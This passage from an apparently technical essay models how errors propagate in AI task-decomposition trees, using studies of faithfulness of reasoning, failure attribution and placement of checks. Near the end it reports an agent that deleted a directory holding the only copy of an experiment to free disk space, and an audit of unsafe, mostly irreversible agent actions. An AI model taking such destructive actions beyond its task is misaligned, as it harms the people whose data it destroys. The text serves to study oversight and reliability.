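If an experimenter marks hotel A as full and the tree still answers yes, the measured influence is zero. This can happen because the rooms node correctly used hotel B, or because the root used the assumption that any town can host 60 people in June instead of the subanswers.

*Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) shows how easily a test can confuse these possibilities. The experiment reversed the first step in an AI agent's reasoning and counted an unchanged answer as a sign that the reasoning was only for show. In one case, the reversed step denied that humans cause climate change, and the agent still reached its original conclusion. But Khanzadeh reports that the agent often noticed the contradiction in a later step and returned to its previous view. A parent that does this is repairing an error, as a tree needs it to. The evidence is also thin,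 since the overall result comes from 30 pieces of reasoning.

Edits that should change the answer can help to separate a robust rule from an ignored subanswer. In the conference tree, the two predict different results:

| Change to the subanswers | Parents that apply the rules | Root that ignores the subanswers |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel A "full" | Yes | Yes |
| Hotels A and B "full" | No | Yes |
| Hall "taken" | No | Yes |
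| All subanswers removed | No basis for an answer | Yes |

A node that phones the hotels would also answer yes in the second row, so the experimenter should remove the node's phone access during the test or check whether the node used it.

Basu and Chakraborty found that written reasoning raised DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy on GSM8K by 55 points, yet deleting any single sentence changed its answer less than 4% of the time. The model needed the reasoning as a whole, so redundancy is a better explanation than bypass. They also tested Claude Opus 4.6 on artificial film reviews they had written. When a review gave a single clue to the writer's opinion, deleting a sentence of the model's reasoning changed the answer 3% of the time. When the clues conflicted, as in a review that praised the story but not the acting, it changed the answer 35% of the time. Deletions seem to matter more when the remaining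 sentences support different answers.

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) also warns against judging a model from one type of task. Replacing the content of one class of reasoning step with text from another problem barely changed accuracy on average, but lowered it by 8.8 points on a logic benchmark whose steps depend closely on each other.

The difference between robustness and bypass matters for oversight. A root that ignores its subanswers has a t of zero for all of them, so the effective node count is 1, which looks ideal even though the root is answering the whole question without help. If the root's own error rate on that question is 30%, the tree fails 30% of the time, and a reviewer who checks every subanswer and finds no mistakes has learned almost nothing about whether the root answer is right.

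Showing the parent only the subanswers and the rule for combining them, and not the original question, prevents this kind of bypass. But it removes information that the parent could use to spot a wrong subanswer. A compromise is to let software combine the subanswers by the rule, and have a separate node answer the question after seeing the question, the subanswers and the rule. If the two answers disagree, someone should look at the subanswers again.

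## Correct answers with wrong steps, and failures traced to one step

When researchers alter subanswers, the results depend on which errors they plant, whereas finished runs contain errors that arose on their own. In the conference tree, 78% of runs give the right answer but only 57% are free of errors, so about 27% of the right answers should have at least one wrong step behind them. If the all-or-nothing model were correct, none of them would.

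### Right answers with errors behind them

HotpotQA's questions each need facts from two Wikipedia articles. One asks in which year Guns N' Roses promoted a film starring Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former police detective. In *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer the Single-Hop Sub-Questions?*, Tang, Ng and Tung (2020) split 1,000 such questions into two subquestions each and tested three systems, all now obsolete, on both the questions and the subquestions. Of the questions each system answered correctly, 49.8% to 60.4% had at least one subquestion that it got wrong. For the Guns N' Roses question, one system correctly answered 1999 but named the wrong film in its answer to a subquestion.

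Part of this came from strict marking, and the range is about 38% to 49% if near matches count as right. More importantly, Tang and colleagues asked the subquestions separately, so the wrong subanswers weren't steps on the way to the right answer. They suspect that the systems matched words in the question to words near the answer in the text, which would be bypass rather than a tree absorbing an error.

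Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, looked at the working itself. People with doctoral-level mathematics searched for the earliest error in 3,400 solutions by twelve open-weight models, which are also out of date. Among solutions with a right final answer, the share containing an error rose with difficulty:

| Problems | Right answers with an error in the working |
|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 3.5% |
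| MATH (competition problems) | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (also olympiad level) | 51.8% |

Some of these errors were missing justifications rather than false statements. The annotators discarded about 30% of the solutions because they couldn't agree on them, and they had more trouble agreeing on the difficult problems.

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, sorted the flaws in solutions that reach the right answer into six types. The most common was ignoring a condition, such as dividing by x without checking that x isn't zero. In another type, the "miracle step" of the title, a model goes through confused or invalid steps and then suddenly writes down the correct result.

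Mang and colleagues also tested stronger models on 32 questions. GPT-5 used flawed reasoning in 4 of its 29 correct answers, and o4-mini in 12 of its 25. These aren't general rates, because the questions were chosen from those where a small model's correct answers had all relied on flawed reasoning. They also note that o4-mini wrote so little that its reasoning was sometimes hard to judge.

The most useful sample is a recent one. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solve 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. Of the 237 solutions, 154 had the right answer, and 24 of those (16%) contained a false step. Yeadon and colleagues then worked out what part each false step played:

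| Role of the false step | Solutions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired, or part of an abandoned attempt | 8 | The model gave a wrong rank for a quantum channel and calculated the right one several steps later |
| Side remark | 7 | The model misdescribed a wave's phase, but the question asked for its amplitude |
| The result didn't depend on it | 7 | A wrong factor of 1 or −1 entered the result twice and cancelled |
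| No valid argument for the answer | 2 | The model reasoned about the wrong property of a violin |

In 22 of the 24 solutions, the rest of the argument still supported the answer. Because the sample is small, the true share of solutions without a valid argument could be as high as a quarter.

### What counts as an error

These percentages can't be compared directly, because the researchers counted different things. Yeadon and colleagues counted any false statement, even if the model later corrected it, but didn't count plausible claims that lacked a proof. Without the eight repaired or exploratory cases, their figure would fall from 16% to 10%. Mang and colleagues did nearly the opposite, instructing their automated screening to exclude slips that a model corrected itself but include unproved assumptions and patterns guessed from a few cases. Pandit and colleagues, whose benchmark consists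 mostly of proofs, were stricter still and gave no credit for a step that relied on an insufficiently justified claim.

In a decomposition tree, whether a mistake should count towards ε depends on what the node passes to its parent. A mistake that the node corrects before answering doesn't affect the parent, so it shouldn't count. An unproved claim that happens to be true also does no harm in that instance, but a node that guesses will sometimes pass on a false claim.

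Experts also disagree about individual solutions. Yeadon and colleagues compared labels from physicists with labels from a debate between two AI models. The labels agreed 79% of the time on whether a solution contained an error. When both marked a step, it was the same step only 51% of the time. The lead author had to settle the label in 16 of the 24 cases, so the count of 24 is uncertain.

### Lucky answers and robust answers

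One part of the violin question asked whether attaching a mute to the bridge would raise or lower a resonance frequency. The model argued that the amplitude would fall and answered "down". The frequency does fall, but because the mute adds mass. Correcting the step leaves the answer unchanged, so the error is inconsequential by the but-for test, like wrongly marking hotel A as full.

The conference tree has a node that checks hotel B, but no step in the violin argument checks that amplitude and frequency move in the same direction.

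In an example from Mang and colleagues, a model was given a point's position after six rounds of two reflections and a shift, and was asked where the point had started. The model should have undone six rounds but lost count and undid two. Its answer was still right because every two rounds return the point to where it was. If there had been five rounds, undoing two would have given the wrong answer.

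Luck of this kind raises the measured success rate without making the method any better on the next question. Memorisation can do the same. Mang and colleagues made their small model answer without any working and looked at its 64 most likely answers. These included the right one for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of the problems with other flaws. The researchers think the model had partly memorised the answers, which wouldn't help with a question nobody has answered before. Testing a tree on several versions of a question, with different true answers, is a simple way to tell luck from robustness.

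### Finding the decisive error

When a run fails, researchers usually look for the decisive error, which Xia and colleagues define as the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. Zhang and colleagues introduced this task along with its standard benchmark, Who&When. The benchmark contains 184 failed runs by groups of AI agents, with the decisive step marked by hand.

In early tests, even the best reasoning models of the time found the step that caused a failure less than 15% of the time, according to *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (Yeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). One reason is that the consequences of an error often look worse than the error itself. In one run, an agent clicked the wrong link at step 12, landed on an irrelevant page, and spent the later steps on failed attempts to recover. A judge looking for the most obvious trouble would choose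 one of those attempts instead of step 12.

Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, designed a method called SOAP to correct for this. It works in two stages:

1. A small open-weight model reads the run, and SOAP gives each step a score based on how poorly the model's internal activity fits patterns found in other failed runs.
2. SOAP adds to each step's score according to the scores of later steps that drew on it, judging by where the model directed its attention.

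SOAP selects the step with the highest final score as the likely error. On the two parts of Who&When, it found the step marked as the error 47.6% and 34.5% of the time. GPT-4o, an old model, found it 14.8% and 6.9% of the time when given the whole log at once. This is a large improvement, though the 34.5% comes from only about 29 test runs. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues also tuned the method on some runs with marked errors, so it still relies somewhat on the labels it was meant to avoid.

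A higher score on Who&When means better agreement with the people who marked the steps. Those people couldn't check their choices by replacing a step with a perfect one and rerunning the agents, so some of their choices may be wrong.

Knowing that a run failed can distort the judgement of which step caused the failure. Yeadon and colleagues gave seven models up to 50 physics solutions that contained no known error, along with a wrong answer presented as correct. The share of solutions in which the models claimed to find an error rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the new cases, the models placed the error in a step of the working rather than in the conclusion. A model asked to explain a failure may similarly find fault with a sound step.

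### Repairing failed runs by changing one step

A more direct approach is to change a step and see whether the run succeeds. Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, tried this on 1,299 failed runs by single agents. For each step before the last, a model proposed three small corrections. If any of them led to success, the step counted as responsible for the failure. This repaired 555 runs, or 43%:

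| Benchmark | Failed runs | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 330 | 173 (52%) |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 488 | 201 (41%) |
| SealQA Hard (web research) | 146 | 32 (22%) |
| MedBrowseComp (medical web research) | 335 | 149 (44%) |

The result suggests that many failures have a small, fixable cause, but it is weaker than it looks because only 201 of the 555 repairs, just over a third, were certainly checked by running something again. These were the MBPP repairs, for which Bonagiri and colleagues tested the corrected program. Even there the totals are inconsistent, since the 523 passes and 488 failures add up to more than the 947 problems. For the two web benchmarks, a language model judged whether the altered run would have succeeded. For GSM8K, the paper mostly describes a prediction, but in one place it describes a rerun. People who checked samples from the web benchmarks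 confirmed 45 of the 51 repairs they could judge. This supports the grading but doesn't show what the agents would have done after the change.

A replacement step can also include the solution. If an experimenter replaces "food: €25,000" with "food: €12,000, so the conference is affordable", the second half states the conclusion that the parent node is supposed to produce. In CausalFlow, the model that proposed corrections was given the right answer and instructed not to use it directly. When Bonagiri and colleagues removed the answer, the share of corrections that worked on SealQA Hard fell from 63% to 41%, in a test on 21 runs. The share fell by 6 points on MedBrowseComp and did not fall on the maths or programming tasks. But one step in the programming task is the entire program, so changing a single step can mean writing a new solution.

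Trying many corrections can also make failures appear repairable by chance. A run with ten steps to test gets 30 attempts. If each attempt had a 2% chance of succeeding for reasons unrelated to the step, 45% of these failed runs would appear repairable. The experiment needed a control in which the model rewrote steps without trying to correct them.

A successful repair also doesn't show that the step introduced a mistake, because the step may only have passed on one it inherited. The method is good for finding places where a fix would work, which may be all a developer needs, but less good for counting fatal errors.

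### Failures with several causes

The 744 runs that CausalFlow didn't repair may have needed information the agent never found, or better proposals. Some may have contained several errors, each enough to cause failure, like the wrong hall and food answers, so no single correction could help.

How common this is depends on the size of the tree. If N nodes are all necessary and errors are independent, the share of failures that one correction would fix is

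Nε(1−ε)^(N−1) / (1 − (1−ε)^N),

which is the chance of exactly one error divided by the chance of at least one. For 127 nodes with a 1% error rate, it is 50%. At 5% it is only 1%, so almost no failure has a decisive error in Xia and colleagues' sense. In the conference tree, where few nodes are necessary and few runs contain two errors, one correction would fix about 90% of failures.

Yeh and colleagues therefore dropped the requirement that correcting one step must make the run succeed. They marked every wrong step that contributed to the failure and that no later step corrected. This includes failures with several causes, but whether a step "contributed" is a matter of opinion. These steps are also hard for models to find. On 88 failed runs by tool-using agents, 22% of the steps that GPT-5 named were among the marked ones, compared with 28% for steps picked at random.

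Where failures begin also depends on how the work is divided. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* compared four ways of assigning the same five subtasks to AI workers, using 40 invented cases and running each five times. One worker doing everything got 72% right, two intermediate divisions both got 83%, and five narrow workers got 77%. The earliest failure was typically in deciding which country's rules apply when one worker did everything, and in the last step when there were five, where the other results are combined to decide whether the supplier or the customer accounts for the tax.

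One explanation is that narrow workers are better at simple decisions, but the last worker loses context it needs to combine them. The first failure can also move to the last step without that step getting worse. Suppose the country step fails 20% of the time and the last step 10%, independently. The first failure is then at the country step in 20% of runs and at the last step in 8%. If narrower work cuts country errors to 5%, the last step becomes the most common place for the first failure, at 9.5% of runs, although its error rate is still 10%.

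The study is a pilot, and the intermediate divisions' lead over the five narrow workers didn't reach the threshold set in advance. Still, it suggests that smaller subtasks don't always make a tree more reliable. Splitting can move the difficulty to the node that combines the answers, where an error is more likely to be fatal.

### Why successes and failures each mislead

The share of all errors that are fatal can't be measured from right answers alone or from wrong answers alone. Runs with right answers contain no fatal errors, because a fatal error makes the answer wrong, and every run with a wrong answer contains at least one error that mattered.

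The conference tree shows how large the distortion can be. With a 5% error rate and one cost error in five large enough to matter, these are the shares of errors that are fatal, alone or as part of a set:

| Runs examined | Fatal share of errors |
|---|---|
| Right answers only | 0% |
| Wrong answers only | 79% |
| All runs | 45% |

Combining the two samples works only if they have the right proportions. Zheng and colleagues deliberately chose equal numbers of right and wrong answers. In their OlympiadBench sample, 661 solutions contained an error and 500 of those had a wrong answer, which suggests that 76% of flawed solutions fail. But that depends on the half-and-half split. Let a be the share of a model's answers that are right, and h the share of right answers with an error behind them. If every wrong answer has an error behind it, then

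share of flawed solutions that fail = (1−a) / (1−a + ah).

With h at 32.2%, the share is 93% for a model that gets 20% of the problems right and 44% for one that gets 80% right. In practice h would probably change too, since better models may make fewer errors even in solutions that reach the correct answer.

The physics sample doesn't have this problem, because Yeadon and colleagues kept right and wrong answers in the proportions the models produced. Of the 107 solutions with an error, 83 (78%) had a wrong answer. That is probably the best figure here for hard questions and strong models, but it is a share of solutions rather than errors, and a failed solution can contain several harmless errors as well as a fatal one. Yeadon and colleagues recorded only the first false step because they thought judging which error caused the failure would be less reliable.

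Reviewers may also miss more errors when the answer is right. In another part of the physics study, eight models looked for errors with and without seeing the correct answer. Seeing it raised the share of wrong solutions they caught by 30 percentage points. Among solutions with a right answer but a false step, the share they caught fell by 8 points, which may be due to chance. If people behave similarly, the count of 24 flawed solutions with correct answers is too low, and the true share of flawed solutions that reach a wrong answer is below 78%.

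Comparing failed and successful runs of the same task, as Cuadron and colleagues did for SABER, partly controls for question difficulty. A better measurement would sample runs regardless of outcome, have reviewers mark the errors without knowing the outcome, and then correct each error in turn and rerun the nodes above it. None of the studies described here did all three.

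## How reliable each node must be

The designer of a tree usually starts with the success rate the tree needs and asks how often each node can afford to err. If errors are rare and independent, a run contains εM fatal errors on average, where M is the effective node count. Suppose that a later check also repairs each otherwise fatal error with probability c. The chance that no fatal error remains is then about e^(−εM(1−c)). Setting this equal to the target P and solving for ε gives

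ε ≈ −ln(P) / (M(1−c)).

Here are the allowed error rates without any repair (c = 0) for three binary trees, each with 127 nodes:

| Target | Every node necessary (M = 127) | Half of errors get past each parent (M = 7) | A quarter get past (M = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.08% | 1.5% | 5.3% |
| 99% | 0.008% | 0.14% | 0.50% |
| 99.9% | 0.0008% | 0.014% | 0.05% |

For a 90% target, a node can err about once in 1,200 answers in the first tree and once in 19 in the last.

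A repair rate of 50% doubles every figure in the table. The root has no node above it to repair its mistakes, so the formula is wrong to allow any error rate as c approaches 100%. Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, similarly point out that in a chain where each step can check what it receives, even perfect checks leave the errors that the step itself introduces. So unless someone checks the final answer, the root can err at most 10% of the time for a 90% target, even if checks repair everything below it.

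For the conference tree, M is 4.8 if one cost error in five is large enough to matter. A 95% target then allows an error rate of about 1.1% per node, compared with 0.47% under the all-or-nothing model.

The nodes don't all have to be equally reliable. Engineers face a similar problem when they divide a system's reliability target among its parts. Reliability Analytics' *Reliability Allocation* begins with an equal split, in which three equally expensive subsystems must each be 90% reliable for the whole to reach 72.9%. It then describes a method from AGREE, a US defence advisory group on electronics. This method gives each part an importance factor, which is the probability that the system fails if that part fails. A part with half the importance can fail twice as often, other things being equal. Suppose we divide the conference tree's error allowance this way among the eight nodes that don't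 concern hotels. The root, hall, rooms and cost nodes can then each err 0.64% of the time, and each cost figure can err 3.2% of the time.

### What the measured shares would allow

If a share f of all errors is fatal, M is f times the number of nodes, and the allowed error rate is 1/f times what the all-or-nothing model allows. Two sets of measurements give very different values of f:

| Errors | Fatal share | Increase in allowed rate | Allowed rate for 127 nodes and a 90% target |
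|---|---|---|---|
| Planted, BIG-Bench Hard | 40.9% | 2.4 times | 0.20% |
| Planted, MMLU | 22.3% | 4.5 times | 0.37% |
| Planted, GSM8K | 3.9% | 26 times | 2.1% |
| Natural, computer use | 81% | 1.2 times | 0.10% |
| Natural, software engineering | 28% | 3.6 times | 0.30% |

Jia and Mu put the planted errors into the reasoning of Gemma, a small model. The other figures come from *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, in which agents still solved the task after their first mistake 19% of the time in computer use and 72% in software engineering. The paper attributes the difference to feedback, since a failing test can expose a programming error the agent missed.

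These shares already account for self-correction, because Jia and Mu counted an edit as harmful only if the final answer was wrong after the model had had a chance to fix it. Combining the 40.9% with a c of 50% for self-correction would count the same repairs twice, and would allow almost five times the all-or-nothing rate instead of 2.4 times. So c should cover only errors that the model wouldn't have fixed itself and that are caught by checks absent from the experiment.

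These multipliers are a poor basis for designing a real tree. Jia and Mu's figures come from single chains of reasoning, with one error planted in an otherwise correct solution. If the human readers' estimate of 24% for BIG-Bench Hard is more accurate, the first multiplier is 4.2 instead of 2.4. The share also depended on position, rising from 19.7% for edits with one or two steps left to 41.0% for those with nine or more. In a tree, an error at the root has no steps left and is always fatal. In the figures for natural errors, some agents may have failed because of a second, unrelated mistake.

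### Where the formula fails

The formula ignores errors that are fatal only in pairs. If a tree has J such pairs and the errors are independent, the allowed rate is the solution of

Mε + Jε² = −ln(P).

The single pair in the conference tree makes no visible difference. But in a tree with M = 2, 20 pairs lower the allowed rate for a 90% target from 5.3% to 3.8%.

Shared causes can do much more damage. Suppose the organisers can accept a 1% chance that the nodes for hotels A and B are both wrong. Each is wrong 5% of the time, so if their errors are independent, both are wrong in only 0.25% of runs, which looks safe. Now suppose that 2 of those 5 percentage points come from a booking website that both nodes read. When the website is right, each node errs 3.06% of the time (3/98), so

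P(both wrong) = 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0306² = 2.1%.

That is twice the acceptable level. More careful reading can't bring it below 2%, and neither can a third hotel node that uses the same website.

AI models from different developers can make similar errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates, like the number of piano tuners in a city. Different models' errors had a correlation of 0.59, so 30 estimates from different models were equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones. Errors were not detectably more alike among models from the same family. By contrast, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors. Using models from several developers is therefore a sensible precaution, but it doesn't justify assuming that their errors are independent.

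Errors can also make later errors more likely. In *Locating Hidden Failures*, software-engineering agents erred on 3.0% of steps that followed a correct step and on 40.4% of those that followed a wrong one. At these rates, about 4.8% of all steps would be wrong in the long run. Two neighbouring steps would both be wrong 1.9% of the time, over eight times as often as if their errors were independent. Some of this clustering would occur even if no error caused another, because hard tasks produce more wrong steps. For the formula, it is best to use 3.0% as ε, since it measures fresh errors. When measuring the share of errors that are fatal, it is best to let the later steps run freely, so that the share includes any damage from further mistakes.

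A tree's resistance to an adversary depends on the size of its smallest minimal cut set, which is one in the conference tree and 16 in the 81-leaf tree of majority votes. An adversary who controls 15 of those 81 leaves can change the root answer only if errors also occur elsewhere in the tree. But if each of the other 66 leaves has a 10% error rate, about seven of them will be wrong in an average run.

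### How to spend a checking budget

Suppose node i errs at rate εᵢ, a share fᵢ of its errors is fatal, and a check costs kᵢ and catches a share d of the errors. The check then lowers the tree's failure rate by about εᵢ · fᵢ · d. If d is the same everywhere, it doesn't affect the ranking, so the best use of the budget is to start with the node that has the highest value of

εᵢ · fᵢ / kᵢ

and work down the list. Moving money from a node lower on the list to an unchecked one higher up always prevents more failures.

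This reasoning assumes that the benefits of different checks add up. When they overlap, the ranking has to be recalculated after each choice, and the resulting set of checks may not be the best possible. *How Much Does Correctness Cost?* (2026) proves that, in its model of a network of weak agents with a few strong correctors, choosing correctors by benefit per unit of cost achieves at least 63% (1−1/e) of the largest error reduction possible within the budget.

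In the conference tree, with a 5% error rate, suppose the organisers can afford four equally expensive checks. Each catches 80% of errors and raises no false alarms.

| Checks | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 78% |
| Four, spread at random over the 11 nodes | 84% |
| Four, on the root, hall, rooms and cost nodes | 92% |

Targeting the checks cuts the failure rate from 22% to 8%, while spreading them cuts it only to 16%.

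After the four targeted checks, the hall node and the food figure each still cause a fatal error about 1% of the time. The food figure is the better choice for a fifth check, because a second check of the hall may miss the same errors as the first. The time each check takes can also change the order. If confirming the hall takes 20 minutes and rereading the caterer's quote takes two, rereading the quote should come first, because it prevents twice as many failures per minute.

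In *Sherlock*, Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) planted faults in more than 100 AI workflows to work out which nodes most needed checking. Faults in the final node did the most damage, followed by those in the first node. Among the nodes in between, those with more inputs were more vulnerable. Placing checks in that order gave higher accuracy than placing them randomly or evenly on the same budget. The model running the workflows was small and is now old. The researchers also ranked nodes only by the damage an error there would do, so they could waste checks on a node that hardly ever errs.

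Ro and colleagues found that some checks lowered accuracy, and that a check could cost up to 53 times as much as the answer it checked. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) adds that if checking and answering share a token budget, a check has to help more than using the same tokens on the answer would.

A cheap check can also rely on the same faulty source as the work it checks. Anand and Singh model a choice between such a check and an independent one that costs more. For example, suppose an error about a hotel happens 5% of the time and costs the organisers €5,000 if nobody catches it. A check that catches 80% of such errors saves €200 on average, before the cost of the check. Rereading the hotel's website costs €10 but catches nothing if the website is out of date, while ringing the hotel costs €50 and catches 80% either way. If b is the chance that the website is out of date, rereading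 is worth 200(1−b) − 10 euros and ringing is worth 150, so ringing is better once b exceeds 20%. Anand and Singh tested their rules mainly in simulations, so the logic is more useful than any particular threshold.

Shared mistakes can also mislead people about where to check. If three voters each err independently 10% of the time, they split two to one in 27% of cases. Those cases include 96% of the wrong majorities, so checking only split votes is very efficient. But workers who receive the same wrong evidence can all repeat one error, as Kurni (2026) points out in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*. If this makes all three voters wrong in a further 2% of cases, checking split votes catches only 56% of the wrong majorities.

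### Nodes that only seem harmless

Targeted checking relies on knowing which errors are harmless. An organiser who thinks the hotel errors are harmless might give those nodes to a cheaper model that is wrong 30% of the time. That model would wrongly report both hotel A and hotel B as full in 9% of runs. The success rate would fall from 92% to 84%, which cancels the gain from targeting the checks. If hotel B really were full, every error about hotel A would be fatal unless another mistake hid it.

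Testing reduces this risk, but it takes many trials. Suppose 100 nodes of a large tree seem harmless. In each of 50 trials, an experimenter picks one of them at random, plants an error in it and reruns the tree. The root answer never changes. With 95% confidence, the average fatal share for these nodes could still be as high as 5.8%, so together they could add 5.8 to the effective node count. If the rest of the tree contributes 2, the allowed error rate for a 90% target could be anywhere from 1.4% to 5.3%.

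Asking a model which steps caused past failures is unreliable. In *Locating Hidden Failures*, the best of six recent models used as judges found the first mistake in 26.8% of software-engineering runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs.

An error can also do serious damage without affecting the root answer. One agent in that study ran out of disk space, deleted the largest directory it could find, and completed its task. The directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The deletion is inconsequential under the but-for test, which covers only the answer. Designers of agents that can act on the world should count such losses as failures too, which raises the effective node count.

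### Very high targets

Suppose a shared cause ruins the root answer in a fraction s of runs, however careful the individual nodes are. Ordinary errors must then fit into what remains of the allowance:

ε ≈ (−ln(P) − s) / (M(1−c)).

With M = 7, no repair and s at 0.5%, the effect depends heavily on the target:

| Target | Allowed rate without the shared cause | Allowed rate with it |
|---|---|---|
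| 90% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| 99% | 0.14% | 0.07% |
| 99.9% | 0.014% | None is low enough |

A designer aiming for 90% reliability overall can almost ignore the shared cause, but at 99.9% even perfect nodes wouldn't be enough. The only remedy then is to remove the cause or find a check that doesn't depend on it.

Voting has the same limit. Meyerson and colleagues invert their formula to find the lead k that an answer needs in order to win at each of N necessary steps:

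k ≥ ln(P^(−1/N) − 1) / ln(ε/(1−ε)).

For 127 necessary nodes that each err 5% of the time, a lead of three votes is enough to reach a 90% target, and a lead of four is enough for 99.9%. Such leads take little compute, but if the most common answer is wrong at 0.1% of nodes, the tree succeeds at most 88% of the time. To reach 90%, that share has to be below 0.08%, the same figure the first table gives for ordinary errors without voting. Better models may not solve this, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that more accurate models shared more of their errors.

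Irreversible errors limit what repair can achieve. If a share u of fatal errors is irreversible and later steps repair a share c of the rest, the allowed rate is

ε ≈ −ln(P) / (M(u + (1−u)(1−c))).

If M = 7, the target is 99% and one in ten fatal errors is irreversible, going from no repair to perfect repair raises the allowed rate of fatal errors from 0.14% to 1.4%. Repair can't raise it further, but preventing half of the irreversible errors would then double it. If the agent doesn't recognise the danger, something outside it has to prevent the error. The audit in *Locating Hidden Failures* flagged 65 unsafe actions, of which 75% were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent acknowledged no risk before acting.
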